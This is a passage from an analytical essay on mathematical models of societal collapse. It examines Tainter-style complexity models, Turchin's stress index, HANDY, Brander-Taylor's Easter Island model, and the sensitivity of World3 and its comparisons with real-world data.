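Production, *aRE*, peaks when *R* = *E* + *b/a*. The economy peaks later, when *R* has fallen to *b/a*. If *R* starts at 1 and *E* at 0.01, with *a* = 0.5 and *b* = 0.1, production peaks when the economy has reached about 70% of its largest size. By the time the economy stops growing, production has fallen by almost half. A graph of production against the size of the economy therefore rises and then falls, much like Tainter's curve of benefits against complexity.

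A larger version of the model adds stocks of bureaucracy and pollution. The economy loses capital to the bureaucracy while its resources run out, so it often falls faster than it rose. Bardi calls this a Seneca collapse, after the Roman philosopher who wrote that growth is slow and ruin is rapid. Cutting the bureaucracy during the decline does not bring back the earlier prosperity, because the resources have been used up.

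This gives Tainter less support than it seems to. The two-stock model produces his curve without a bureaucracy, because any economy that depends on a shrinking stock will do so. Bardi and colleagues found similar loops in World3 and in data on nineteenth-century American whaling, as the whales ran out. The curve is at least as much a sign of depletion as of costly administration.

Schunck, Wiedermann and colleagues (2021), in *A Dynamic Network Model of Societal Complexity and Resilience*, came closer to Tainter's own mechanism, because their resource never runs out. They simulated 400 linked groups of people, all of whom start as labourers. Whenever a random shock pushes energy output per head below what the society needs, it turns one labourer into an administrator. Administrators produce nothing, but the labourers linked to them work more efficiently. Total output is

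output = R(N + M^1.05)

where *R* is the year's supply, *N* the number of labourers without an administrator and *M* the number with one. In a year without a shock (*R* = 1), an administrator linked to 20 labourers raises output from 400 to about 402. Once nearly everyone has an administrator, each new one removes a worker and costs about 1.4 units. That makes the next shortfall more likely, which leads to another appointment, until nobody is left working. The society lasts longer if a few people switch roles at random, about one per step. But in the basic model it can respond to trouble only by appointing administrators and can never dismiss one, so the modellers had largely built in the collapse.

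### Turchin's three pressures

Peter Turchin, an ecologist who turned to history, attributes social breakdown to competition among elites. His structural-demographic theory builds on work by the sociologist Jack Goldstone on early modern revolutions. When labour is plentiful, wages fall behind the rest of the economy. Employers and landowners gain, and more people become rich or train for high positions. Suppose a society of 1,000 people has ten elite members who share 30% of its output, so each gets 30 times the average income. If wages fall and the elite share rises to 40%, each gets 40 times the average. If the number of elite members then doubles, each gets only 20 times the average, although the elite as a whole still receives 40% of output. Some of those who lose out in this competition turn against the system and find followers among the badly paid.

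Meanwhile the state borrows to keep elites content and to pay for order. Turchin combines the pressures in an index of political stress:

stress = (U·A/w) × (n/ε) × (D·T)

The first bracket measures the discontent of ordinary people. In it, *w* is their wage relative to output per head, *U* is the share of people living in cities and *A* is the share in their twenties. In the second, *n* is the number of elite members per government post and *ε* is their income relative to output per head. In the third, *D* is state debt relative to output and *T* is the share of people who distrust the state. If relative wages fall by a fifth, the number of elite members per post doubles, their relative income falls by a third and relative debt rises by half, the index rises more than fivefold.

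Turchin and the historian Sergey Nefedov traced such cycles, each two or three centuries long, in England, France, Russia and ancient Rome. Unlike Malthus's theory, theirs accounts for the civil wars that continued in England into the late fifteenth century, even though labour was scarce and wages rose after the Black Death. Turchin and Nefedov attribute these wars to a surplus of nobles that the plague had not removed. The index is the weaker part of the theory, because multiplying the pressures is an assumption and nobody can measure political stress separately to check it. In 2010, Turchin used the theory to forecast that American unrest would peak around 2020.

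### Kemp on domination

Luke Kemp, who studies catastrophic risk at Cambridge, put inequality at the centre of his explanation of collapse in *Goliath's Curse* (2025), after examining more than 400 societies over 5,000 years. He calls states and empires Goliaths because a few people in them dominate the rest by force. He thinks they arose where rulers could seize stored grain, a small group could monopolise weapons, and people could not easily leave the land. In his account, elites then compete for wealth and status, take more from ordinary people, and make corruption, infighting and bad decisions more common. This weakens the society until a drought, disease or invasion brings it down.

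Kemp also argues that past collapses often benefited ordinary people. Skeletons suggest that people in parts of the former Roman Empire became taller after it fell. That fits his view, but a Malthusian would expect it too, since fewer people shared the same land. Kemp expects a modern collapse to be much worse, because states now have nuclear weapons and few people could feed themselves.

Nearly every large state in history was very unequal, including those that lasted for many centuries, so the presence of inequality cannot explain why a state fell in one century and not another. Kemp's argument holds only if rising inequality preceded collapses more often than it preceded long periods of stability, and records of ancient incomes are too thin to settle that firmly.

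### Two equations for people and a resource

A small mathematical model can at least test whether a proposed mechanism would produce a collapse. In these models, collapse means a fall in population. Brander and Taylor, two economists, modelled an island where people live off a renewable resource, such as forest and soil, that anyone may use. With *S* as the resource and *L* as the population,

dS/dt = rS(1 − S/K) − αβLS

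dL/dt = L(φαβS − m)

The resource regrows logistically at a rate *r* towards its maximum *K*, which measures forest and soil rather than the number of people they can support. The harvest depends on worker productivity (*α*), the share of labour spent harvesting (*β*), and the sizes of the population and the resource. Without a harvest, the population would shrink at a rate *m*, and *φ* sets how strongly food raises population growth.

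For Easter Island, Brander and Taylor chose *K* = 12,000, *α* = 0.00001, *β* = 0.4, *φ* = 4, *m* = 0.1 and *r* = 0.04, with time in decades. Setting both equations to zero gives the steady state:

S = m/(φαβ) = 0.1/0.000016 = 6,250

L = (r/αβ)(1 − S/K) = 10,000 × (1 − 6,250/12,000) ≈ 4,800

The islanders grow from forty settlers to about 10,000 people after 900 years, twice the number the island can support in the long run. By then they have used up nearly half of the resource. It keeps shrinking for about another 250 years, and the population falls to about 3,800 by 1722, when the first Europeans arrived.

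The population overshoots because it grows faster than the resource it depends on. On an untouched island, the population grows by 9.2% a decade, while the resource can regrow by at most 4%. By the time food becomes scarce, there are already too many people. The reindeer on St Matthew Island had the same problem with lichen.

If *r* is raised to 0.35, which Brander and Taylor thought plausible for islands with coconut and fan palms, the resource recovers nearly four times as fast as people multiply. Those trees bear fruit within about ten years, whereas Easter Island's palm needed 40 to 60. The same formula gives a steady state of 41,927 people, and the population peaks at 42,245, less than 1% higher. If the resource adjusted instantly, its level would always be K(1 − αβL/r), and substituting this into the population equation gives Verhulst's logistic, which never overshoots.

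The resource's growth rate therefore determines how many people the island supports and how the population reaches that level, but not how well people live. Extra food leads to extra people until each person again eats just enough to keep the population constant. If *K* is below 6,250, the population has no steady state above zero, and settlers eventually die out. Brander and Taylor suggested that this explains the Polynesian "mystery islands", which had once been settled but were empty when Europeans arrived.

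They acknowledged that their conversion of palm-growing times into growth rates was very rough, that they had assumed nobody managed the forest, and that differences in institutions might explain why other islands fared better. They also left out technical progress and the fall in birth rates that comes with wealth, and wrote that a model of the modern world would need both. Even so, they thought their model might fit Rwanda, where the population quadrupled between 1950 and 1994 and conflict over land grew worse before the civil war. Archaeologists have since disputed whether Easter Island's population crashed at all before Europeans arrived.

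Others kept the two equations and changed the assumptions. Pezzey and Anderies (2000), in *Further economics of Easter Island*, assumed that everyone needs a minimum amount of the resource, which makes the overshoot and collapse more extreme. Taylor, in *Environmental crises past present and future*, added rules against overharvesting and a tipping point below which both the resource and the population disappear. Better rules make that outcome less likely but do not always prevent it.

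### HANDY: commoners, elites, nature and wealth

Motesharrei and colleagues thought a model of a historical society needed classes and stored wealth, so their HANDY (Human and Nature Dynamics) model has four stocks: commoners *C*, elites *E*, nature *N* and wealth *W*.

dC/dt = (3% − commoners' death rate) × C

dE/dt = (3% − elites' death rate) × E

dN/dt = γN(λ − N) − δCN

dW/dt = δCN − everyone's consumption

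Only commoners work, and *δ* is how much of nature each of them turns into wealth. Each commoner consumes a subsistence wage, and each elite member consumes *κ* times as much. When stored wealth falls below ten years of this consumption for the whole society, everyone's consumption shrinks in proportion. The death rate is 1% a year for people who consume at least the subsistence wage, and it rises towards 7% as consumption falls to zero.

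The first route to collapse does not require elites. If everyone is a commoner, the outcome depends on how heavily each person exploits nature. At the best rate of exploitation, nature stays at half its maximum, where it regrows fastest.

| Extraction per worker, relative to the best rate | Population nature can support | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75,000 | Levels off smoothly |
| 2.5 | 48,000 | Overshoots, swings and settles |
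| 4 | about 33,000 | Booms and collapses, repeating indefinitely |
| 5.5 | about 25,000 | Nature, wealth and population all fall to zero |

Stored wealth makes the overshoot worse, because people keep eating and multiplying after nature has begun to decline. The permanent collapse in the last row depends on treating a tiny remnant of nature as zero. In the exact equations, nature regrows in proportion to what is left, so it can become very small but never reach zero.

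Elites can also cause a collapse, even in a society that exploits nature at the best rate. If they consume 100 times as much as commoners, they still get 67 times the subsistence wage when commoners' pay falls to two thirds of it. At that pay the number of commoners stops growing, but the number of elites keeps growing by 2% a year. Motesharrei and colleagues started one run with 0.001 elites. After 500 years there are about 22, too few to have much effect. After about 680 years there are 750, and they consume as much as the 75,000 commoners that nature could support. The commoners starve, production stops, and the elites starve after them, while nature recovers.

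This result follows from the assumption that elites always multiply and never lose their status. Motesharrei and colleagues stabilised an unequal society by cutting *κ* to 10 and setting birth rates of 6.5% a year for commoners and 2% for elites. But commoners in that society receive a twelfth of the subsistence wage and die at 6.5% a year, so they live about 15 years on average.

### What critics and later modellers found

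The paper drew wide attention before publication, when a *Guardian* blog reported it as a warning about modern civilisation. NASA said it had not solicited, directed or reviewed the work, as reported in *NASA Clarifies Its Role in Civilization-Collapse Study*.

Tainter, whom Motesharrei and colleagues cite repeatedly, called their paper "trivial and deeply flawed" in Discover's *Judging the Merits of a Media-Hyped 'Collapse' Study*. He objected that they never defined collapse, and he said that no evidence showed elite consumption bringing down any ancient society. He also said that a modeller who chooses the assumptions can easily get the expected result. In a review of the field, Tainter argued that explanations of collapse come and go with the issues of the day, and he thought inequality was the latest. The anthropologist Steve Rayner told Discover that whether empires look fragile depends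 on how one divides up history. Motesharrei and colleagues count the ends of several Chinese dynasties as collapses, while Rayner saw China as a single civilisation about 4,000 years old.

Tainter's point about evidence is hard to answer. Motesharrei and colleagues described HANDY as a framework for thought experiments, but they also claimed that its results agree with the historical record. Tainter's complaint about assumptions applies to every model here, including those built on his own theory. It is a reason to change the assumptions and see which results still hold, as later researchers did.

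In *Population collapse in Elite-dominated societies* (2019), Akhavan and Yorke looked for conditions under which they could prove that both classes die out. They also let some elites become commoners, which can avert the collapse because it stops the unchecked growth in numbers that made the elites so destructive.

Grammaticos, Willox and Satsuma (2019), in *Revisiting the Human and Nature Dynamics model*, removed the classes. The modeled society could still reach a steady state, cycle forever or collapse. Tonnelier found in 2023 that in the original HANDY, a steady state and a cycle of booms and busts can both be stable with the same parameters. The outcome then depends on where the society starts, so knowing every rate exactly would not be enough to predict it. Patry and colleagues, in *Modeling the effects of natural disasters, wars, and migrations on sustainability* (2024), added random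 disasters to a one-class version and found that small shocks did not change the long-run outcome much.

Badoual, Grammaticos and colleagues (2026), in *The HANDY model with non-renewable resources and societal effects*, added a stock that people can only use up. A larger stock lets the population grow bigger and last longer, but it cannot sustain a society that consumes more than it can get from renewable sources. Let *u* be consumption per person, *h* the most a person can extract from nature, and *C* nature's capacity. With constant consumption, a steady population is possible only if

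u < h < u + C

If *h* is below *u*, people cannot extract enough to live on. If *h* is above *u* + *C*, they deplete nature faster than it can recover.

This condition also helps to show what happens when pollution and land clearance reduce *C*. In one simulated society, *u* is 1 and *h* is 1.9, so *C* has to stay above 0.9, barely below its undamaged value of 1. The population dies out if the damage is permanent, but survives if nature recovers as the population falls, even with a delay. In another, *u* is 0.6 and *h* is 1, so *C* can drop to 0.4, and the society survives permanent damage unless it is severe. Badoual and colleagues write in their abstract that permanent damage "inevitably" brings collapse, but their simulations support the weaker wording in their conclusion, that collapse is "often unavoidable".

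They also tested late interventions. In one run, cutting extraction from nature by 44% shortly before the collapse only delayed it. Cutting consumption as well saved the society, but starting slightly later would have failed. Once the much smaller population had stabilised, it could return to the old rates of extraction and consumption without collapsing.

### One collapse, two explanations

These models can be used to show that a mechanism is enough to cause a collapse. Brander and Taylor showed that ordinary population growth and a slow-growing forest are enough to cause a boom and bust, without war, drought or folly. In the HANDY model, elites who multiply without limit can ruin a society whose environment is healthy. These results count against the claims that a collapse must have a dramatic cause and that protecting nature is always enough to prevent one.

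These models cannot show that a real society worked as they describe, because different mechanisms produce similar population curves. Brander and Taylor, for example, thought their model might fit the Maya decline because deforestation and soil erosion had reduced harvests. Motesharrei and colleagues presented the same decline as an example of collapse through inequality, in which nature recovered but the population did not. Both models can produce a population that rises for centuries and then falls steeply. Choosing between them would require knowing the state of the soil and forests when the decline began, and who went hungry first.

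## Does World3's collapse depend on its assumptions?

Meadows and colleagues called overshoot and collapse a conclusion "justified under all the assumptions we have tested so far". Nordhaus noticed that *Beyond the Limits* was a little more cautious, reporting only that collapse had been by far the most frequent outcome in thousands of runs. But modellers choose which runs to make, so the frequency of collapse mostly reflects what they thought worth trying.

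World3 still collapses under most changes to its constants, but not when steady technical progress is added. Collapse here means a large and fast fall in simulated population or industrial output.

### Adding technical progress

In 1972 the ecologist Robert Boyd published a modified version of Forrester's World2 in *Science*. He added a stock for technology, which grew over time, raised food production, cut pollution and made resources last longer. He also let births fall further as living standards rose. Population levelled off and living standards stayed high, with no collapse. Because Boyd built in a technological optimist's assumptions, his result is not evidence that technology will behave this way. It does show that Forrester's pessimistic result depended just as much on the assumptions Forrester built in.

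*Models of Doom* (1973), from the Science Policy Research Unit at the University of Sussex, is the most thorough critique of *The Limits to Growth*. The MIT team had tested one-time improvements. The Sussex group instead assumed that each year people found or recycled a little more ore and released a little less pollution per unit of output. Improvements of roughly 1 to 2% a year postponed the collapse indefinitely.

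World3's numbers help explain why such small improvements are enough to avoid collapse. The model has 250 years' worth of ore left in 1970, at that year's rate of use. If discovery and recycling add 2% of that amount each year, they add five years' worth annually, while the standard run uses about four and a half in 2015. Industrial pollution in the model follows resource use, so if pollution per unit of resources also fell by 2% a year from 1970, the yearly flow in 2015 would be less than twice its 1970 level instead of more than four times. Growth in resource use then slows by itself, because families shrink and use per person flattens out as people get richer.

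Technological progress has a cost, however, which is why the later comprehensive technology scenario still ends in a mild decline. As in Nordhaus's growth formula, the outcome depends on how fast technology improves, but here it also depends on what the improvements cost, and running the model cannot determine either number.

The Sussex group's other well-known test was weaker. The group ran the equations backwards from 1900, which implied that a huge population had crashed in the late nineteenth century, though no such crash happened. But even a good model of a cooling cup of coffee would fail in the same way, because running a model backwards magnifies any error that shrinks when it runs forwards. Soil fertility in World3, for example, can recover with a lag of about three years. Over twenty years, an error with that lag shrinks by a factor of e^(20/3), or nearly 800. When the model runs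 backwards, an error of 0.1% in 1900 becomes an error of about 80% in 1880.

### Changing three constants by 10%

In 1976, Vermeulen and de Jongh tested World3 without altering its structure. They changed its constants by small percentages to find which ones affected the results most, then changed those together. Changing three of them by 10% each in the simulated year 1975 averted the population collapse. *Uncertainty analysis of the Limits to Growth model* (Heath, Stappenbelt and Ros, 2019) describes combinations based on the capital-output ratio, the share of industrial output that people consume, and the average lifetime of industrial capital.

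Ten per cent sounds small. But industrial growth in World3 is the difference between two much larger numbers: reinvestment adds 11.7% to the capital stock each year and wear removes 7.1%. Putting the altered constants into the growth formula, s(1 − f)u/k − 1/L, gives this:

| Constants | Output reinvested (s) | Capital-output ratio (k) | Lifetime in years (L) | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
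| Original | 37% | 3.0 | 14 | 4.6% |
| Each 10% towards slower growth | 32.7% | 3.3 | 12.6 | 1.5% |
| Each 10% towards faster growth | 41.3% | 2.7 | 15.4 | 8.0% |

At 1.5% a year, industry takes 47 years to double instead of 15. World population was growing by about 2% a year in the 1970s, so output per person would have stopped rising. If that was the combination that worked, Vermeulen and de Jongh prevented the collapse by ending the growth of income per person, which is close to the remedy that Meadows and colleagues recommended. This is embarrassing for the MIT team because nobody had to decide to end that growth, and the world's capital-output ratio wasn't known to within 10%.

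Austin and Cottler, who ran a similar analysis in 1977, wrote that the output of a model this sensitive is of little practical interest.

Graham Turner, an Australian researcher who has compared World3 with data since 2008, reran the altered versions in 2013. According to *Update to Limits to Growth* (Branderhorst, 2020), a Harvard master's thesis that Turner supervised, he agreed that the model could be sensitive but still found overshoot and collapse. (Branderhorst later published as Gaya Herrington.) His result and that of Vermeulen and de Jongh may both be right, though they seem to contradict each other. With the slower constants, growth stops once extraction takes 20% of industrial capital, which happens when 40% of the resource is left. If resource use grows by 1.5% a year, the world reaches that point around 2050. Industry would still peak and decline, but the population, smaller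 and less dependent on industry, might not crash before the run ends in 2100.

### A million runs

Heath and colleagues found no earlier study that had varied all of World3's inputs at once. They rewrote the 1974 model in C++ and ran its standard scenario a million times, each time drawing new values for every constant and table from ranges around the originals. This method, called Monte Carlo analysis, uses the spread of the results to show how much the uncertainty in the inputs matters.

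Where the 1974 technical report contained enough data, they set the width of a constant's range from the scatter in that data. Otherwise, they used a rule of thumb. A constant based on intuition or a single source got a standard deviation of 15 to 20% of its value, and one with three or more sources got 5 to 10%. They admitted that these widths were essentially arbitrary.

The results varied widely. The standard deviation of population reached 0.43 of the 1970 population, or about 1.5 billion people, in a model whose standard run peaks at about seven billion. In 2030 the middle 90% of runs covered a range of 3.76 billion people. The standard deviation reached 0.54 of the 1970 value for industrial output per person and 3.6 times the 1970 value for pollution, so the model gives almost no useful information about the level of pollution.

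Yet more than 95% of the runs had nearly the same shape. Heath and colleagues plotted a sample of 100, in which some populations peaked above ten billion, one stayed low throughout, and two rose slowly until 2100 without falling. This is good evidence for part of the 1972 claim, that within World3's equations the constants mainly affect the timing and height of the peak. Nebel (2023), in *Recalibration of limits to growth*, fitted the constants to recent data and got the same pattern of overshoot and collapse.

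However, the 95% is not the probability that the real world will decline, partly because Heath and colleagues assumed that the errors were independent. Suppose statisticians had overstated the world's industrial capital by 10%. Both the capital-output ratio and the lifetime of capital would then be 10% too high, and the two errors would nearly cancel, lowering growth only from 4.6% to 4.2%. Independent draws miss that link, and they also produce simulated worlds that contradict the historical record. If industry had grown at 1.5% a year since 1900, it would have grown less than threefold by 1970, compared with about 25-fold at 4.6%.

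Errors in the constants can also be correlated. If the three industrial constants each have a standard deviation of 10% and are drawn independently, all three shift at least 10% towards slower growth in about one run in 250. If a single cause, such as a general shift from factories to services, moved all three, that combination would be far more common, and so would runs without a crash. The share of runs that decline therefore depends on a sampling rule that nobody has checked against real-world data.

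For each table in each run, Heath and colleagues drew a single random number, which shifted the whole curve up or down. Steep steps in the curves therefore stayed steep, including the one in the extraction table that makes the standard run turn so sharply. That table could instead have extraction's share of industrial capital rise in a straight line, from 5% with 60% of the resource left to 70% with 20% left.

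| Resource left | Growth of industry, original table | Growth of industry, straight line |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | +4.6% | +4.6% |
| 50% | +4.0% | +2.6% |
| 40% | +2.7% | +0.6% |
| 30% | −1.0% | −1.4% |
| 20% | −3.4% | −3.4% |

Growth still ends, and slightly earlier, but it slows gradually over a long period of depletion instead of reversing abruptly, so people would have more warning. Industry declines either way because nothing in the model replaces the resource.

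Heath and colleagues said they had not tested that last feature. World3 has no separate renewable resource, which they wrote makes a collapse nearly certain. They added that a renewable sector would not necessarily prevent one, and cited a 2012 energy model in which total energy production falls sharply after 2060 even though renewables grow strongly. They also kept every input at its early value throughout each run, so none of the million runs includes the 1 or 2% yearly progress that the Sussex group added.

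Hayes found smaller structural choices while translating the program. World3 multiplies its four influences on life expectancy, one of which is health services, and then limits the result to between 20 and 80 years. If health services fell to zero, the product would be zero, and the lower limit would raise it to 20 years. If the model added the influences instead, life expectancy would lose only the contribution from health services. Neither choice is obviously correct. Drawing the constants a million times does not test this choice, because the model multiplies the influences in every run.

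### Chaos and thresholds

Nordhaus drew a more general lesson from a model much smaller than World3. Output *Y* depends on the number of workers *L*, with diminishing returns:

Y = θ₁L − θ₂L²

Higher income leads to more births, and this period's babies are the next period's workers. If births are simply proportional to output, then in suitable units the whole model is one line:

next L = θ₁L − θ₂L²

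With θ₁ = 1.04 and θ₂ = 0 there are no diminishing returns, and the economy grows steadily. When both are 3.5, it grows and then swings in a regular cycle. When θ₁ is 4.0 and θ₂ is 4.1, it grows and then fluctuates without ever repeating. This last case is chaotic, meaning that tiny differences at the start become very large. A difference doubles each period on average, so an error of one in a million becomes as large as the population itself after about twenty periods. Nordhaus thought that modellers who could be surprised by an equation this simple should be humble about a model with 150 equations.

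The warning is fair, but the example does not show that World3 is chaotic. In the one-line model, θ₁ is the factor by which an uncrowded population grows each generation. Below 2, the population rises smoothly to its ceiling. Between 2 and 3 it overshoots and settles, above 3 it cycles, and chaos begins at about 3.57. Malthus's Americans, who doubled in 25 years, had a θ₁ of about 2. The million runs also suggest that World3 is not chaotic. Chaotic paths would stay scattered, but the spread of World3's populations begins to narrow after 2070, as most of them fall towards 3.5 billion.

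Thresholds are a more serious problem for the model's users. Kohring, in *Avoiding Chaos in Wonderland*, studied Wonderland, a toy world with four variables: population, output per person, the state of the environment, and pollution per unit of output. The outcome depends mainly on how fast pollution per unit of output falls. Growth continues indefinitely if it falls 4% a year, but at 1% the environment fails after about 90 years, followed by output and population. Kohring tested rates in between and put the boundary between these outcomes at about 3.85%. Changing most of the other parameters affected the size of events but not whether a boundary existed.

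For most of those 90 years, the two worlds have the same population and output curves, so someone living in Wonderland could not work out which side of the line they were on even from perfect measurements of both.

In 2012, Rodrigo Castro made a related objection to a recent paper by Turner. Turner had asked whether the world was on the cusp of global collapse, since the data had stayed close to World3's standard run. Castro replied that such arguments are premature when they rest on simulation models. If small changes in the parameters can change the future that World3 projects, a good match with past data does not establish which future is coming.

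### Behaviour or forecast

Defenders reply that critics judge World3 by the wrong standard. Turner (2008) repeated the MIT team's own caution that the runs show types of behaviour, not exact values. Branderhorst accepted that World3 can be sensitive but thought this was a problem only for a model meant to make predictions. On this view, World3 can still describe what happens when an economy runs into its limits, even if it cannot date a crisis to within a few years.

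That is a good answer to critics who complain about dates and levels, and the million runs support it, but it is a poor answer to Boyd and the Sussex group. They changed the mode of behaviour from collapse to continued growth by adding technical progress, which the economy had shown for two centuries. Branderhorst objected that the Sussex group judged World3 by the standards of linear modelling, which do not suit system dynamics. That may be true of some of the group's statistical complaints, but the runs with technical progress used the MIT team's own method.

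The defence also does not fit the 1972 book, which forecast with certainty that growth would stop within a century unless the system changed. Edmonds and Gershenson (2013), in *Modelling Complexity for Policy*, advise caution when a model built and tested for one purpose is used for another. Their example of a legitimate modest use is Thomas Schelling's simulation of segregated neighbourhoods, which could not forecast any real city but did refute the belief that segregation requires strong prejudice.

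World3 refutes the belief that a growing economy is safe if it removes each limit once, when it reaches it, and this result holds when the constants are changed. The suddenness of the fall is much less robust, because it depends a good deal on the shape of one table. The claim that growth must end in a fall within a century is the weakest, because it needs the structural assumption that technology does not keep improving or that the improvements cost too much. Evidence for that assumption has to come from outside the model.

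### Scenarios that nobody ran

Even with the equations fixed, modellers must choose which futures to simulate. *The Limits to Growth and Cold War Political Economy* (2026) argues that the scenarios in the 1972 book effectively rank ways to develop. In its reading, every path that assumes growth, capitalist or socialist, leads to collapse, and the only way out is to stabilise population, industrial capital and pollution together. The article does not allege that the MIT team planned this. It criticises the team for leaving out property, class conflict and differences in power between countries, and so treating ecological limits as a management problem for the whole world, although the burden of stopping growth would fall very unevenly.

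This describes the 1972 runs accurately, but the outcome depends more on the model's equations than on the choice of scenarios. More scenarios of the same kind would not have revealed a second way to avoid collapse.

Other modellers started from different questions. The review *World Models Resources and Environment* (1979) credits *The Limits to Growth* with encouraging rival world models, "if only to prove that Meadows et al. were wrong". The MIT team had asked what would happen if present trends continued. A group in Bariloche, Argentina, asked how the world could best use its resources to improve everyone's life, and its model looked for the allocation of labour and capital that would meet basic needs and lengthen lives. A model built around that question naturally produces a programme of redistribution rather than a warning like World3's.

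In *Numerical Optimization in System Dynamics Models*, Costa-Alves, Gourdain and Gallard (2026) used World3 to ask, as the Bariloche modellers had with their own model, which policies would best achieve a chosen goal. They pointed out that setting policies by hand leaves most of the possible ones unexamined. They refitted 55 constants to historical data and had an optimiser choose the settings of seven policy levers over a hundred years, once to maximise human welfare and once to minimise the ecological footprint. The two goals produced different policies, with a range of compromises between them. Some of these compromises reduced the environmental impact with a moderate loss of welfare.

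Industrial investment is lower in all these solutions than in the standard run. This agrees with the advice of the 1972 book, though the solutions leave more choice about how far to reduce investment. The compromises depend on how heavily the optimiser discounts the future, and Costa-Alves and colleagues warn that their discount rate favours the near term.

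## Has the world followed World3's curves?

The MIT team built the 1972 runs on data that ended in 1970, so later data can test them. Several researchers have compared that data with the curves, and most report a close match. Almost all of the match comes from decades in which every scenario showed growth, yet supporters of *The Limits to Growth* often cite it as evidence that a collapse (a steep fall in industrial output and food, then in population) is near.

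### Turner's comparisons

Turner (2008), in *A Comparison of the Limits to Growth with Thirty Years of Reality*, set data for 1970 to 2000 beside three of the 1972 runs: the standard run (BAU), comprehensive technology (CT) and the stabilised world (SW). He measured the gaps with the normalised root mean square deviation, or NRMSD:

NRMSD = √(average of (model − data)²) / (average of data)

A score of 0.1 means that the curve typically misses the data by about a tenth of the variable's average size.

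The standard run scored below 0.2 on every variable except the death rate. In 2000, its food per person differed from the data by about 5%, and its industrial output per person by no more than 15%. The other two runs generally had too much food and too many services, and less than half the observed build-up of carbon dioxide. Turner also pointed out that every 1972 run was still growing in 2000, although many critics had said that the book forecast a collapse before then.

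World3's population curve fitted well partly by luck, because the model overestimated both births and deaths and the errors cancelled. It still did better than extrapolating the 1970 growth rate of 2.1% a year, which would have given about 6.9 billion people in 2000, 12% more than the actual population. World3 correctly projected that growth would slow.

The comparison favored the standard run, however, because CT and SW assume that the whole world changed course in 1975. The world did not cut its pollution per unit of output to a quarter that year, so data that rule out these two runs mostly confirm that the assumed changes did not happen, which was already known.

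Turner left out the alternative that mattered most, BAU2, the run with twice the ore. Extra ore makes no difference in World3 until extraction costs start to rise, when 60% of the stock is left. With resource use growing by about 3.3% a year from 1970, the standard run reaches that point around 2012. Until then the two runs have the same population, industry, agriculture and pollution, and differ only in how much ore remains, so data on population, food or industry up to 2010 could not distinguish them.

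Data on nonrenewable resources could show which of the three scenarios the world is following, if anyone knew how large the original stock was. Turner assumed that metals would not run short and counted only energy. He estimated the original stock at between 60,000 and 150,000 exajoules; the world now uses roughly 600 a year. On the low estimate, 76% of the stock remained in 2000, and on the high estimate, 91%. That range is wide enough to contain all three scenarios.

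In the same paper, Turner extended the low estimate and found that extraction would start to take noticeably more capital around 2030, which fits badly with a collapse in the 2010s. If energy use grows by 2% a year from its 2000 level, half of the low estimate is used up by about 2030, matching his date, and half of the high estimate by about 2070.

### The date of 2015

Turner (2014), in *Is Global Collapse Imminent?*, which expanded a 2012 paper, extended the data to 2010 and again found BAU closest. He did not recalculate the statistics, and his industrial figures stopped in 2007, before the financial crisis. He took a sequence of events from the standard run: industrial output per person would fall sharply from about 2015, the death rate would rise from about 2020, and population would fall by about half a billion a decade from around 2030. He wondered whether the financial crisis was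 already the start of the collapse. The Australian economist Quiggin (2015), in *Is global collapse imminent?*, thought this a bold prediction to make with 2015 only months away.

Turner knew that matching curves was not enough, so he also checked the mechanism behind the collapse. He argued that extraction's share of capital should be roughly 1/EROI, the energy spent to get each unit of energy. Estimates of EROI for oil were between 10 and 20, which gives a share of 5 to 10%. This agrees with World3's table, which has 10% when half of the resource is left.

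This test is sensible, but it covers only the flat part of the table. The standard run collapses because of the steep part, which the world has not yet reached. Turner also tried a version in which technology keeps extraction cheap until about a tenth of the stock remains. In that run, growth continued for longer, and the collapse came one or two decades later and was steeper. Shale oil was already making such a delay plausible in 2014, so his own experiment was a reason not to expect the fall in 2015.

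His more general defence was that World3's sectors are so interlinked that a serious flaw in one would cause errors in the others. This argument has some merit, since a badly built model would probably have gone wrong somewhere in thirty years. But the births and deaths show that errors can also hide each other, and a flaw in how the model treats scarcity can't affect other sectors before scarcity arrives. Turner had accepted much of this in 2008, when he wrote that full confirmation needed either a collapse or an independent check of the model's thresholds.

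### Four scenarios with nearly the same past

In a 2021 article, Branderhorst compared four scenarios from the 2004 version of World3, including BAU2, with data on ten variables, such as human welfare and the ecological footprint. A scenario earned a point for a variable if it fitted the data best and stayed within set margins of error for both the variable's level and its rate of change. If scenarios tied for best fit, each got a point.

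| Scenario | Variables on which it fitted best |
|---|---|
| BAU | 4 |
| BAU2 | 6 |
| CT | 7 |
| SW | 3 |

For two variables, no scenario qualified as a close fit. Branderhorst concluded that BAU2 and CT were closest and that the data were not enough to choose between them. Growth stops in both scenarios within about a decade of 2020, but the decline that follows is steep in BAU2 and gentle in CT, so she left open whether the world was heading for a collapse.

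The ranking rests on small differences. The four scenarios missed the welfare data by 4%, 2%, 1% and 1%, and BAU, BAU2 and CT missed population by 5 or 6%. With levels this close, the order depends on how fast each curve rose in its last five years, and a single new figure can change that rate considerably. Branderhorst also relaxed her margin for one variable, where two scenarios had narrowly missed it. She warned in her thesis that a few more years of data could cancel or even reverse the result.

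The stock of resources should have distinguished BAU from BAU2, but it did not, apparently because of a mistake. Branderhorst set the stock to 1 in 1900 in every scenario and reported that BAU and BAU2 then have the same curve. But resource use is the same in both scenarios until resources get scarce, so BAU2's stock, which is twice as large, should shrink half as fast in percentage terms.

A match with a scenario's curves can mean little, because the world fitted CT's curves without doing what CT assumes. CT has technology improving by 4% a year, which should have cut pollution emissions by 10% between 2000 and 2020. Carbon dioxide emissions instead rose by more than a third.

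Her figures also show that, by the last years of the comparison, food per person was falling in all four scenarios but rising in reality. For BAU, its rate of change was off by −342%. This error is the model's change minus the real change, divided by the real change, so food per person was falling about 2.4 times as fast in the model as it was rising in reality.

### What stands in for a sector

Most of World3's variables have no exact counterpart in official statistics, so researchers use proxies, and the choice of proxy affects the result. Branderhorst used both carbon dioxide and plastic as proxies for pollution, and the BAU curve was 20% below the first and 59% above the second. Turner used both electricity and literacy as proxies for services per person, and by 2000 the two were about 20% apart. Literacy also has a ceiling of 100%, so its growth must slow whatever happens to hospitals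 and schools.

Researchers usually use carbon dioxide to represent pollution because it lasts, spreads around the globe and has good records. But World3's pollutants poison soil and people, while carbon dioxide does its damage through the climate. The excess of carbon dioxide over its 1900 level is now between four and five times what it was in 1970, and in the model soil damage becomes serious when pollution reaches ten times its 1970 level. Even if the carbon dioxide curve matched the model's perfectly, it would not test how much harm a given amount of pollution does, and in BAU2 that harm ends growth.

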